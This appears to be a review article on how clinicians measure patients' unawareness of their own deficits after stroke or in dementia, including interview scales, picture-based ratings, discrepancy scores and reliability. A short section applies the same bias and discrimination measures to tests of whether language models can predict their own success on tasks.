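# Measuring unawareness of one's own deficits: awareness scales, discrepancy scores and tests of AI self-prediction

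## What it takes to measure whether someone knows their own limits

Anosognosia is a patient's lack of awareness of a deficit caused by brain damage or disease. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word in 1914 for patients who did not acknowledge their hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body that often follows a stroke. Clinicians now also use it for people who do not know that they have gone blind, that their memory is failing or that their personality has changed. Gainotti (2026) points out in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that a patient with several disabilities may be unaware of one and fully aware of the rest. Clinicians measure anosognosia with interviews, questionnaires and tests in which patients predict how well they will perform. AI researchers have recently begun to ask whether their own systems know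 what they cannot do.

One patient's case shows why awareness of deficits is hard to measure. *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, by Aimola Davies, White and Davies, retells the case, which House and Hodges published in 1988. An 89-year-old woman had a stroke in the right half of her brain, which paralysed her left side. Six months later she agreed that her left arm was weak, and weaker than her left leg. The examiners then demonstrated to her that the arm did not work at all and that the leg barely did. When asked, she accurately rated the strength of her elbow and hand at zero out of ten, and that of her hip, knee and foot at two. Yet she also insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if people would only let her, although she needed a wheelchair to get about.

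### Experience, acknowledgement and consequences

Whether this woman counts as unaware depends on what the examiner asks her. Aimola Davies and colleagues therefore distinguish three failures. A patient may not experience a failed movement as it happens, which they call concurrent unawareness. A patient may not acknowledge the impairment itself, and keep saying that the arm is fine. Or, like this woman, a patient may acknowledge the impairment but not appreciate its consequences for walking, washing or getting dressed.

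One account treats anosognosia as a failure of belief, in which a person doesn't acknowledge the impairment or doesn't appreciate its consequences. It treats concurrent unawareness as a failure to experience the impairment as it happens. In principle, either can occur without the other. Someone who has lost the sense of where a limb is may feel nothing wrong when their arm fails to move, yet work out from other evidence that it is paralysed. Someone else may vividly feel each failed attempt but remember none of them, and so go on believing the arm works.

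The distinction makes a large difference to the numbers. Marcel and colleagues examined 64 stroke patients in 2004, and the chapter tabulates their results: 19% had anosognosia for the arm, while 39% had it for activities of daily living. These were the same patients, and the rate doubled with the question. The interview that Aimola Davies and colleagues propose accordingly takes the matters one at a time. The examiner has the patient try to move each limb without being able to see it, and asks what the attempt felt like. Then come questions about whether the limb works, before and after a demonstration in full view, and finally questions about everyday tasks, again before and after an attempt. (Other researchers call it anticipatory awareness when a patient foresees a difficulty, and emergent awareness when the patient notices it only during the attempt.)

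### The deficit, the self-report and the reference standard

A measure of unawareness needs an established deficit, a self-report, and a reference standard to compare the self-report with, such as a relative's rating, a clinician's judgement or a test score. An error in any of the three can make an aware patient appear unaware, or the reverse.

The deficit itself can be hard to establish. Many stroke patients keep some movement in the affected limb, and those who say they can move it are partly right. For that reason, some researchers would study only patients with complete hemiplegia. But this excludes patients who have a weak arm and insist it is as strong as the other, and even mild weakness can have serious consequences for dressing or feeding oneself.

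Examiners can also mistake a correct answer for unawareness, as Aimola Davies and colleagues found in their own clinic. They asked a man whose right side was completely paralysed whether he could tie a handkerchief to a ring with a knot. This is a standard question because the task usually takes two hands, and a wrong "yes" is a good predictor that the patient will overestimate their ability on other two-handed tasks. The man said yes, then tied the knot with his left hand. The examiners had established that his arm was paralysed, but not that he couldn't tie a knot. Aimola Davies and colleagues strongly recommend having patients demonstrate, or at least describe, how they would do whatever they say they can do.

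Self-reports mislead for more ordinary reasons. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, warn that patients who repeat the same interview may learn the expected answers and so pass as aware. Aware patients may also seem unaware if they are in pain, because they may mention the pain first and leave out the paralysis as less pressing. Some patients answer correctly and lapse into unawareness a few moments later, and some deny their paralysis in words but behave as if they knew about it. Babinski already suspected that denial might sometimes protect patients from distress, because he had noticed that some of his patients had for years dreaded the disability they now seemed to ignore. An interview alone cannot show whether patients are unaware of their paralysis or unwilling to admit it.

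In dementia research, the usual reference standard is a relative's account of the patient. Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2023), in *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia*, note that subtracting a patient's answers from a carer's assumes that the carer is more accurate. But they cite earlier work in which carers reported more difficulties than objective tests found, and patients' own reports were closer to the test results. In their sample of 916 couples, the gap between the partners' answers was wider when the carer was under more stress. Stress may lead carers to see more problems, or caring for someone with more problems may be more stressful, and a survey at a single point in time cannot show which. Until research separates these explanations, part of the discrepancy score may reflect the carer's state rather than the patient's lack of awareness.

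Professional observers avoid some of this. For stroke patients, Aimola Davies and colleagues use the report of a nurse who has worked with the patient for at least one shift, since nurses' reports agree well with direct observation of tasks like dressing and climbing stairs. A test score can be the wrong standard for judging a patient's self-report, even though it looks more objective than a nurse's report. *Executive anosognosia in progressive supranuclear palsy versus Parkinson's disease* (2026) cautions that results from tests of isolated mental processes do not necessarily carry over to everyday functioning, especially in familiar surroundings with plenty of support. A patient who scores badly on a planning test may therefore be right to report managing fine at home.

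### Three families of method

Existing methods fall into three groups, according to where the reference standard comes from. In a clinician rating, the examiner talks to the patient and grades awareness directly, so the same person supplies the standard and does the scoring. In an informant comparison, the patient and someone who knows the patient answer the same questions, and the researcher subtracts one set of answers from the other. In a performance comparison, patients estimate how well they will do, or have just done, on a task, and the researcher compares the estimate with the result. Researchers call the difference in the last two methods a discrepancy score and interpret it as the degree of unawareness.

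Alexander, Martyr and colleagues, in *Measuring Awareness in People With Dementia*, reviewed 345 articles and counted 76 measures. Of the quantitative articles, 55% compared patients' ratings with informants', 37% relied on a rating from an interview and 24% compared self-ratings with performance (some used more than one method). De Ruijter, Schoonbrood and colleagues, in *Anosognosia in dementia*, sorted the instruments the same way and found no consensus on which method is best. Estimates of how many people with dementia have impaired awareness range from 20% to 81%. Beccherle and colleagues give a range of 15% to 54% for unawareness of hemiplegia after right-sided brain damage. Differences between patient groups explain some of that spread, but both reviews also attribute some of it to how researchers measure awareness.

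Clinicians and informants judge a patient's abilities in general, from memory and impression. Comparing predictions with performance has a large advantage over these judgments, because a prediction about a particular task can turn out true or false. It also allows a finer analysis, because a set of predictions can be wrong in two different ways.

### Bias and discrimination

Suppose a woman attempts ten tasks and succeeds at five. Before each one, she says her chance of success is 50%. Her average prediction exactly matches her success rate, but her predictions are useless for deciding which tasks she needs help with, because they are the same for all ten.

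A man attempts the same ten tasks and also succeeds at five. He predicts a 90% chance of success before each task he completes and an 80% chance before each one he fails. His predictions average 85%, far above his 50% success rate, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to separate his successes from his failures without error.

Bias is the average of predicted minus actual success, so a positive value means overconfidence. It is zero for the woman and 35 percentage points for the man. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail, regardless of how high the predictions are on average. The woman's predictions don't separate them at all, while the man's separate them perfectly. In the clinical literature, Sunderaraman and Cosentino (2017) call these absolute and relative accuracy in *Integrating the Constructs of Anosognosia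 and Metacognition*. They give a more extreme example, in which someone taking a two-item test expects to get the first item right and the second wrong, but does the reverse. This person predicts the total score correctly despite being wrong about both items.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The man's prediction is higher for the success in all 25, so his AUROC is 1. All of the woman's pairs are ties, so her AUROC is 0.5, which means no discrimination. If the man had said 80% before one of his successes and 90% before one of his failures, 16 pairs would be in the right order, eight would tie and one would be reversed. His AUROC would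 then be (16 + 4) / 25, or 0.8, and his bias would still be 35 points.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Someone who adds ten points to every answer will look more overconfident but discriminate exactly as well as before, as long as the answers don't bunch up at 100%. This kind of response style is one reason to be wary of treating bias as a lack of self-knowledge. Most clinical discrepancy scores nevertheless measure bias. They subtract one total from another, which loses the information about which items the patient got right. Sunderaraman and Cosentino knew of no work on how far bias and discrimination dissociate in patients, though their own laboratory had linked the two to different regions of the brain.

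### Reliability

Even a well-chosen score contains noise. If a clinic rates fifty patients, their scores will differ partly because the patients differ and partly because of chance factors, such as which examiner was on duty or how they phrased a question. Reliability is the share of the variation that is not measurement error, so a reliability of 0.9 means that nine-tenths of the variation comes from differences between the patients.

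Researchers estimate reliability in several ways, each of which detects a different kind of error. De Ruijter and colleagues recommend the Clinical Insight Rating scale as one of two instruments for routine use. *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* (2021) cites a correlation of 0.91 between raters for this scale and an internal consistency (agreement among the scale's own items) of 0.85. Both figures are good, but they do not establish that the scale measures awareness, since two examiners who both mistake politeness for insight will still agree with each other. They also do not cover patients whose awareness fluctuates, and whose scores may differ from day to day even when the scale is working properly.

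### The same question for a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model to predict its probability of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks from a benchmark before any attempt, and separately had it do the tasks. This is self-prediction, and it has the parts a clinician needs to measure unawareness of a deficit. The tasks the model fails stand in for the deficit, and the stated probability is the self-report. The marking supplies the reference standard, so bias and AUROC can be used unchanged.

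A self-report means little by itself. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave two models the same computer task 32 times each and checked every attempt automatically. Both models had predicted an 88% chance of success. The larger one, GLM-5.2, succeeded 26 times (81%), while the smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B, never succeeded. On another task, the smaller model predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. It therefore doesn't claim to be good at everything, and judging its self-knowledge requires many tasks.

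It is also hard to establish what a model cannot do. On one of the benchmarks in that study, the small model solved 42% of tasks on an average single attempt, but 85% at least once in 32 attempts. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do a task, and the prediction has to be about how often it will succeed. Researchers can count its successes over repeated attempts, starting the model afresh each time with no trace of the earlier ones, which they cannot do with a patient. Anosognosia is by definition unawareness of what damage or disease has taken away, whereas a model that fails a task has usually not lost the ability and may never have had it. A model may also predict well without knowing anything about itself, by recognising which tasks are hard for everyone.

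## The Bisiach scale: asking stroke patients about their paralysis

The oldest way to find out whether stroke patients know about their paralysis is to ask them. For decades after Babinski, each examiner did this in their own way. McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, found that many reports gave little or no information about how the examiner had judged awareness. Readers need that information to weigh a patient's answers. When Babinski asked one of his patients exactly what her problem was, she complained of backache and phlebitis (inflammation of the veins) and explicitly denied that her left side was paralysed. Her denial is good evidence of anosognosia, but the complaints she chose are not, since aware patients may also mention their pain first.

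Cutting interviewed 100 patients with recent hemiplegia for *Study of anosognosia* (1978), and Beccherle and colleagues credit him with the first scoring system for the severity of anosognosia. He first asked why the patient was in hospital, then whether anything was wrong with the arm or leg, and had the patient try to raise their arms. The Italian neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues built on that interview in *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986), a study of 97 patients. Their four-point scale is still one of the most widely used measures of anosognosia for hemiplegia.

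### The four grades

The grade records how far the examiner has to go before the patient acknowledges the paralysis:

- **0 (none):** the patient mentions it unprompted or in reply to a general question about their complaints.
- **1 (mild):** the patient reports it only when the examiner asks specifically about the strength of the limbs.
- **2 (moderate):** the patient acknowledges it only after the examiner has demonstrated it in a routine neurological examination.
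- **3 (severe):** the examiner cannot get the patient to acknowledge it at all.

Suppose a man has a stroke in the right half of his brain, and three days later he cannot move his left arm. The examiner first asks what is bothering him. He says that he has a headache and has been sleeping badly. If he had mentioned the arm, he would have scored 0. The examiner then asks whether his arms are as strong as usual, and he says they are. If he had admitted the weakness then, he would have scored 1. Next the examiner raises both of the man's arms, asks him to hold them there and lets go. The left arm drops to the bed. When the examiner points this out, the man agrees that the arm must be weak, so he scores 2.

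He would have scored 3 if he had insisted that his arm was only tired and that he could lift it whenever he liked. In *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia*, Karnath and Baier list similar excuses from real patients, who said that an arm was lazy, that it was stiff from the cold, or that somebody was holding it down.

Aimola Davies and colleagues compared nine published interviews and noticed that researchers who ask patients whether they can move a limb do not always ask them to try. Without this demonstration, the examiner cannot tell a score of 2 from a score of 3. The examiner also has to repeat the steps for each limb. McGlynn and Schacter describe a 76-year-old woman who was well aware that her memory was poor and her left arm was paralysed, but who denied that her left leg was paralysed too.

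### Patients who mention something else first

The man in the example didn't mention his arm at first because he had a headache. If he had then admitted the weakness as soon as the examiner asked about it, he would have scored as mildly anosognosic. The main dispute about the scale has been whether that score is right.

Baier and Karnath (2004), in *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited*, used the Bisiach scale on 128 patients with recent strokes and weakness or paralysis on one side. They published the full results in 2005. Twelve patients scored 2 or 3, and another 17 scored 1. Sixteen of those 17 had answered the general question by mentioning another symptom of the stroke, and had acknowledged the weakness as soon as the examiner asked about their limbs. Baier and Karnath concluded that these patients readily accepted the paralysis but were more troubled by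 something else. They would diagnose anosognosia only at grade 2 or above.

Part of this evidence is weak, because grade 1 is defined by acknowledging the paralysis when asked. The new information is that these patients had other complaints. Those complaints could explain why a patient didn't mention the arm, but a patient who was only dimly aware of the paralysis might also talk about a headache. So might a patient who knew about the paralysis and didn't care, a condition Babinski named anosodiaphoria. Grade 1 is therefore ambiguous, which is a good reason not to count it as a diagnosis of unawareness. In 1981, before the scale existed, Willanger and colleagues likewise counted patients as aware if they admitted their weakness when asked directly.

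The choice of threshold greatly affects how common anosognosia appears to be. Of Baier and Karnath's 128 patients, 12 (9%) had it by the stricter threshold, and 29 (23%) did if grade 1 counts. The same calculation is possible for *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), in which Vocat, Staub and colleagues examined patients with a weak left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke. They saw 50 patients about three days after the stroke, 44 after about a week and 19 after about six months, and some patients took part more than once.

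| Patients | Grade 1 or above | Grade 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baier and Karnath, recent stroke | 23% | 9% |
| Vocat and colleagues, 3 days | 50% | 32% |
| Vocat and colleagues, 1 week | 43% | 18% |
| Vocat and colleagues, 6 months | 11% | 5% |

Published rates of anosognosia for hemiplegia range from 7% to 77%. Karnath and Baier argue that inconsistent diagnosis causes much of this variation, and that the range narrows to 10–18% in four unselected samples of recent stroke patients if only grades 2 and 3 count. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) gives wider ranges for patients with right-hemisphere damage, 13–58% overall and 10–32% under strict criteria.

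The threshold cannot fully explain the difference in rates, though. Willanger and colleagues examined 55 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and classed 25 (45%) as unaware, even though their criteria match grades 2 and 3. Eleven of the 25 admitted the problem after trying to move the limb, but usually not for long. The other 14 still denied it after at least three demonstrations. One likely reason for the higher rate is that anosognosia is more common after right-hemisphere damage, which all of these patients had, whereas Baier and Karnath included patients with damage on either side.

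The rate also changes with time since the stroke. In the table, the rate under the strict threshold falls by almost half between the third day and the end of the first week. It may be even higher in the first hours. When Vocat and colleagues asked patients to recall the onset of the stroke, only 35% described their symptoms adequately, and 63% said they had not suspected a neurological cause. Vocat and colleagues acknowledge that poor memory or drowsiness could also explain those answers. A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the side of the damage and the number of days since the stroke.

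Some researchers avoid the dispute by leaving out grade 1. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019), a brain-imaging study, compared 95 patients who scored 2 or 3 with 79 who scored 0. This is a sensible way to look for differences in brain damage, but it cannot show how common anosognosia is. It also makes the two groups look more distinct than they would on an ordinary ward, where some patients score 1.

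### What later interviews added

In 1996, Berti and colleagues published a more structured interview. The examiner asks where the patient is and why, how the left arm is and whether the patient can move it, and then asks the same about the leg. If patients deny any problem with the arm, the examiner asks them to touch the examiner's hand with it and then say whether they have done so. Patients score 1 if they admit they didn't reach the hand but still deny the paralysis, and 2 if they deny the paralysis and claim to have reached the hand.

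Bisiach's scale does not capture this difference. The first patient has noticed that the movement failed but has not concluded that the limb is paralyzed, while the second reports a movement that never happened. In Aimola Davies and colleagues' terms, only the second shows signs of concurrent unawareness. Berti and colleagues also had patients rate how well they could currently perform various actions, from 0 (very badly) to 10 (very well), which extends the interview from the limb to what the patient can do with it.

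In 2000, Feinberg and colleagues introduced a more finely graded scale with ten questions about the arm. Each answer scores 0 for awareness, 0.5 for partial awareness and 1 for complete unawareness or denial, so two patients who would both score 2 on the Bisiach scale can differ by several points. The examiner also lifts the paralysed arm and lets it drop, first on the patient's left and then on the right. Many of these patients also have spatial neglect, a tendency to ignore everything on one side, and may not see the arm fall on the left. Dropping it on the right as well helps show whether neglect is the reason for the denial. It does not seem to explain most denials, however. Vocat and colleagues cite a study in which most patients with both conditions still denied their weakness when the arm was in view on the right.

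In one of Feinberg's questions, the examiner tells patients that the doctors have found some paralysis in their arm and asks whether they agree. This tests whether patients can take in another person's view of the illness. But the question is leading, so patients who tend to go along with doctors may say yes without believing it, and will then look more aware than they would on a neutral question.

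In 2017, D'Imperio and colleagues made a smaller change, giving a score of 1.5 to patients who admit that the arm is weak but blame something other than the stroke, such as arthritis or an old operation. Bisiach's grades have no obvious place for these patients, who acknowledge the symptom but not its cause. Some later researchers have set the threshold for anosognosia at 1.5, so these patients count as anosognosic in their studies, but they might well be counted as aware where the threshold is 2 and the examiner listens only for an admission of weakness.

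### How paralysed a patient has to be

Some researchers would leave out patients who can still move the affected limb a little, since their claims that they can move it are partly true. Vocat and colleagues kept such patients and changed the questions. If a patient with moderate weakness said "I can move my arm", the examiner asked whether it moved as usual. Patients who said that moving was harder than usual scored 1. Those who said it was normal went on to the demonstration, and scored 2 if they then admitted a mild difficulty or 3 if they did not. By the second examination, three of the 44 patients had regained almost normal strength, so they had little weakness left to notice. Leaving them out raises the proportion at grade 2 or 3 from 18% to only about 20%.

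The effect could be larger in a sample with many mild cases. Simioni and colleagues list studies of left-hemisphere patients whose weakness ranged from mild to complete, and others restricted to complete paralysis. Pacella and colleagues included only patients who scored 2 or less for the left arm on a scale of muscle strength from 0 (no movement) to 5 (normal). Even within that range, the anosognosic patients were weaker, averaging 0.15 compared with 0.6 for the others. If weaker patients are more often unaware, a study that includes many mild cases will report a lower rate of unawareness.

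Restricting a study to patients with complete paralysis makes each denial easier to interpret, but the rate of denial it finds applies only to those patients. A clinic would probably do better to test everyone with measurable weakness, adapt the wording as Vocat and colleagues did, and report the results by severity.

### A forty-item battery

Moro, Besharati and colleagues (2021) made the most ambitious attempt to improve on these interviews in *The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*. They assembled 40 items, mostly from earlier work, and gave them to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes in Britain and Italy. The assessment took 10 to 20 minutes. Most items are questions, but in three of them the patient has to lift a tray of glasses, open a book and put on a glove. These tasks are meant to reveal implicit awareness, which is knowledge that patients show in their actions, whatever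 they say. A patient who promptly picks up the tray at its centre with one hand scores 0, and one who tries to lift it as if both hands worked, and fails, scores 2.

Moro and colleagues first classified the patients with the Bisiach and Berti interviews. They counted anyone who reached the threshold on either one (1.5 for Bisiach, 1 for Berti) as anosognosic. After they removed 29 patients with too many missing answers and two who had delusions about their limbs but no anosognosia, 48 anosognosic patients and 52 controls remained. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that groups items whose scores tend to rise and fall together. It produced five groups:

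| Component | Cut-off for a deficit |
|---|---|
| Explicit awareness: what patients say about moving and daily life | 11 |
| Implicit awareness: how they go about two-handed tasks | 0.75 |
| Sense that the limbs are their own | 3 |
| Sense of controlling the limbs, and illusions of movement | 2 |
| Emotional reactions to the paralysis | 6 |

Only the first two, explicit and implicit awareness, distinguished the groups. The AUROC here measures how well the battery separates anosognosic patients from controls, not how well patients know themselves. It was 0.96 for explicit awareness, 0.78 for implicit awareness and 0.98 for the two added together, but below 0.54 for each of the other three. Disturbed ownership of a limb, for instance, was about as common among controls (38%) as among anosognosic patients (42%). This contradicts an earlier study of 79 patients by Baier and Karnath, in which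 all but one of the anosognosic patients had this disturbance and no other patients did. Cutting's results are closer to the MUNA's. Among his patients with left hemiplegia, 29% had strange beliefs or feelings about a limb without denying the paralysis, and only 8% had such beliefs or feelings and also denied it.

For diagnosis, the combined score for explicit and implicit awareness (cut-off 13) is a better choice than the total score (cut-off 27), because the total also includes 19 items about ownership, illusions and feelings. Each of these items is worth up to two points, so together they can add up to 38. In principle, a patient who was fully aware that the arm was paralysed, but hated it and felt it move by itself, could exceed the total cut-off.

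The high AUROCs cannot show that the MUNA is more accurate than the older interviews, because researchers used those interviews to classify patients as anosognosic or not. Many of the MUNA's questions also come from them, so some agreement was inevitable. Of the 52 controls, 15 exceeded a cut-off for explicit or implicit awareness, and Moro and colleagues treat them as cases that the older interviews missed. They may be right about some of them, but 11 of the 15 exceeded only the implicit cut-off, which takes just one hesitation in one of the three tasks. A patient might hesitate because the task is awkward with one hand. Until researchers set the cut-offs against an independent standard and test them on new patients, the 15 could equally be false positives.

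### Repetition, fluctuation and missing reliability figures

Moro and colleagues leave their two general opening questions out of the score because patients can learn the expected answers. This excludes the most rehearsed answers, but a patient who takes the whole battery every week could learn the rest.

Because awareness can fluctuate, Vocat and colleagues gave the Bisiach scale at the start of each examination and an extended version of Feinberg's questions at the end, then converted the two results to a common scale and averaged them. Moro and colleagues instead counted any patient who failed either of two interviews as anosognosic. This catches more patients whose awareness lapses, but it also makes a mistaken diagnosis by chance more likely.

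Reliability figures would show how much these problems matter, but they are largely missing. Beccherle and colleagues give no inter-rater or test-retest figure for the interviews of Cutting, Bisiach, Berti or Feinberg. Moro and colleagues regard only two earlier instruments as validated measures of explicit awareness, and neither is one of these four. They state that they did not assess inter-rater or test-retest reliability for their own instrument, the MUNA. Two examiners scored the transcripts and settled disagreements with a third, but the paper does not report how often they disagreed. It reports an internal consistency of 0.94 for the combined awareness score.

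The nearest substitute for the Bisiach scale comes from Vocat and colleagues, whose two interviews gave scores that correlated at 0.82 about three days after the stroke and 0.76 after a week. These correlations are respectable for two measures taken at different points in an examination, but we cannot tell from them whether a second examiner would have given the same grades.

Inter-rater reliability would be fairly easy to establish, since two people can score the same recording. Test-retest reliability is harder, because many patients will have recovered some awareness if the second interview is a week later, and they may remember the questions if it is the next morning.

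All of these interviews also depend on language. Patients with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by damage to the left half of the brain, may not understand the questions or be able to answer them. Vocat and colleagues recruited only patients with right-hemisphere damage for this reason. Moro and colleagues concede that the MUNA is hard to use with anyone who has trouble with language, even though it includes three practical tasks. Researchers who rely on interviews therefore miss cases of anosognosia after left-hemisphere damage.

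## The VATA-M: rating everyday actions from pictures

Many patients who cannot follow an interview can still understand a drawing and point to a number. For these patients, *Vata-m* (Della Sala, Cocchini and colleagues, 2009) introduced the Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for Motor Impairment. Patients look at drawings of twelve everyday actions, one to a sheet, and rate how much difficulty they have with each. Eight of the actions, such as opening a bottle or dealing a pack of cards, require both hands. The other four are walking, jumping, climbing stairs and riding a bicycle, which require both legs.

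The ratings run from 0 (no problem) to 3 (great difficulty, or impossible), with a smiling face at one end and an unsmiling one at the other. The examiner reads the question aloud or just names the action, and the patient says a number or points. A caregiver, either a relative or a staff member, rates the patient on the same twelve actions. If two caregivers are available, the examiner averages their totals. The examiner then subtracts the patient's total from the caregiver total, so a positive discrepancy score means that the patient reports less difficulty than the caregiver does.

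### One patient's score

Suppose a stroke has paralysed a woman's left arm and weakened her left leg. She, her daughter and her nurse each rate the twelve actions:

| Action | Patient | Daughter | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Washing dishes | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dealing cards | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Clapping | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Four other two-handed actions, added together | 4 | 11 | 10 |
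| **Arm total (out of 24)** | **7** | **23** | **21** |
| Walking | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Climbing stairs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Jumping | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Riding a bicycle | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Leg total (out of 12)** | **8** | **10** | **11** |
| **Overall total (out of 36)** | **15** | **33** | **32** |

The caregivers' totals average 32.5, so her overall discrepancy score is 32.5 − 15, or 17.5. For the arm it is 22 − 7, or 15, and for the leg 10.5 − 8, or 2.5. Della Sala and colleagues interpret the scores as follows:

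| Scale | Aware | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | up to 6.3 | above 6.3, up to 12 | 12.1–24 | 24.1–36 |
| Arm | below 3.8 | 3.8–8 | 8.1–16 | 16.1–24 |
| Leg | below 3.5 | 3.5–4 | 4.1–8 | 8.1–12 |

The woman has moderate anosognosia overall and for her arm, but she is aware of the trouble with her leg. Of the 63 real patients whom Della Sala and colleagues analysed, 14 were weak in both limbs but unaware of the weakness in only one, the arm in ten cases and the leg in four. Nine of the 14 were equally weak in both limbs, so those nine had not just overlooked the milder problem.

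Among arm actions, opening a bottle, washing dishes and dealing cards were the best for identifying unaware patients. Clapping and walking, which examiners often ask about in interviews, were relatively poor.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Two people who know a patient well rarely give identical ratings, so a small gap between patient and caregiver means little. To find out how large a gap is normal, Della Sala and colleagues compared two caregivers' ratings for each of 36 patients, one from a relative or friend and one from a professional. The two totals differed by 1.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. They set the overall cut-off two standard deviations above that average, at 6.3. The same calculation gave cut-offs of 3.8 for the arm and 3.5 for the leg.

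Later papers give different cut-offs. Beccherle and colleagues give 3.8 without mentioning that it applies only to the arm. Pacella, Scandola and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage*, give 3.3 for the arm, although a note to one of their tables has 6.2. The cut-off in *Is This Within Reach?* is any arm score above 3.

The original cut-off for the arm is 3.8, but the choice between 3, 3.3 and 3.8 hardly matters. All ratings are whole numbers, so with one caregiver all three cut-offs separate scores of 3 from scores of 4. With two caregivers, half-points are possible, and the cut-offs disagree only about a patient who scores exactly 3.5. Applying a cut-off to the wrong scale is a much more serious error, because an overall score of 5 is within the normal range of disagreement, while an arm score of 5 means mild anosognosia.

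A more serious problem is that the cut-offs are based on disagreement between two caregivers, and patients may rate less consistently than caregivers. When Della Sala and colleagues repeated the ratings one to three days later, the caregivers' two sets correlated at 0.95 and the patients' at 0.83. Both correlations are good, and they are better evidence of reliability than the older interviews have. But the patients' lower correlation suggests that an aware patient could cross the cut-off by chance more often than the caregivers' agreement would imply.

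The highest score a patient can get also depends on how disabled they are. If the caregiver's total is 10, a patient who admits to no difficulty scores 10, which counts as mild. If the caregiver's total is 6, the patient cannot reach the overall cut-off. Della Sala and colleagues accept this, and state that unawareness of a mild deficit would never count as severe. A "severe" score therefore requires heavy disability as well as little awareness, whereas on the Bisiach scale a patient who keeps denying a slight weakness can still get the top grade.

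Among patients with right-hemisphere damage, Della Sala and colleagues found that the unaware patients had more strength left than the aware ones, the opposite of what this ceiling would suggest. They suggest that a mild weakness may be harder to notice. But these patients may also be partly right, and their caregivers too harsh. The caregivers' ratings correlated at only −0.47 with a physiotherapist's measurements of strength, on which high scores mean strong limbs. Strength explains about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, and the rest may reflect everyday difficulties that a strength test misses or caregivers' errors.

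### Check questions

A patient who misunderstands the test or always points to the smiling face could get the same discrepancy score as one with anosognosia. The VATA-M therefore includes four check questions that do not count towards the score. Two are about easy actions that need only one hand or one leg, such as drinking from a glass, and the examiner expects a rating of 0 or 1. The other two are about actions that hardly anyone could manage, such as juggling five balls or jumping over a lorry, and the examiner expects a 2 or 3.

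A patient who answers 0 throughout fails the questions about impossible actions, and one who answers 3 throughout fails those about easy actions. Someone who points at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four questions, because two of the four ratings are acceptable for each question.

Della Sala and colleagues excluded five of the 68 patients for failing at least one check question, and one of the 100 caregivers for failing two. The five patients were therefore not diagnosed as either aware or unaware of their deficits. Excluding them was sensible because their ratings cannot be trusted, but some may have been unaware as well as confused, and the prevalence figures do not include them.

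Check questions detect only crude response styles. A patient who gives high ratings only to the lorry and juggling questions, and rates everything else as easy, will pass. A patient who understands every question but is too proud to admit trouble washing the dishes will also pass.

Researchers have since made versions of the test for language, memory and daily activities. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT* (Buchmann, Jung and colleagues, 2018) adapted it for stroke patients who can no longer use familiar tools properly. The researchers kept only one check question, the one about the lorry, and seven of their 58 patients failed it. A single impossible action identifies patients who call everything easy, the habit that most resembles anosognosia, but not those who call everything hard. The researchers also warn that poor comprehension may still affect the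 answers of patients with severe aphasia.

In this version, an examiner who has just watched the patient use real tools replaces the caregiver. Among 15 patients with left-hemisphere damage who had trouble with tools, one was unaware of it before the practical tests and three were unaware afterwards. This increase is the opposite of what one might expect the tests to produce, but a change in two patients is too small to interpret.

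### Patients with left-hemisphere damage

Pictures should help most with patients who have damage to the left half of the brain, since many of them have aphasia. In 2009 Cocchini, Beschin and others compared the VATA-M with Berti's interview in 42 such patients. Simioni and colleagues report the numbers:

| | Interview | VATA-M |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 22 | 12 |
| Tested | 20 | 30 |
| Unaware | 2 (10%) | 12 (40%) |

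The VATA-M also reached ten more patients than the interview, so we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the increase in detected unawareness comes from better questions and how much from including patients with worse language problems. Suppose that everyone who managed the interview also completed the VATA-M, and that all ten additional patients were unaware. The VATA-M would then have found only two unaware patients among the 20 who were interviewed, the same number as the interview did. This extreme case is probably not what happened, but because it is possible, we can't conclude from the totals that the interview missed three-quarters of the cases.

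The 40% figure has also not been replicated. Two papers report it, but probably from the same patients. Della Sala and colleagues found that 12 of 30 patients with left-hemisphere damage were unaware, after excluding three others who had failed the check questions. The other paper reports the same three exclusions and the same result. In a later study with the VATA-M, from 2013, only 5 of 28 left-hemisphere patients (18%) were unaware.

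Simioni and colleagues' systematic review covers 25 studies of patients with left-hemisphere damage. It gives the prevalence of unawareness as 3.6% to 50%, though one study in its table reports 2%. Across all the patients tested, the rate is 12% to 15%, depending on which result is used for the two studies that compared methods. These totals include ten reports of one left-hemisphere patient each. All ten patients were unaware, which is presumably why their cases were published. Without them, the rate is 10% to 13%. But researchers could not test 145 of the 640 patients, mostly because of language problems, and nobody knows how many of those were unaware.

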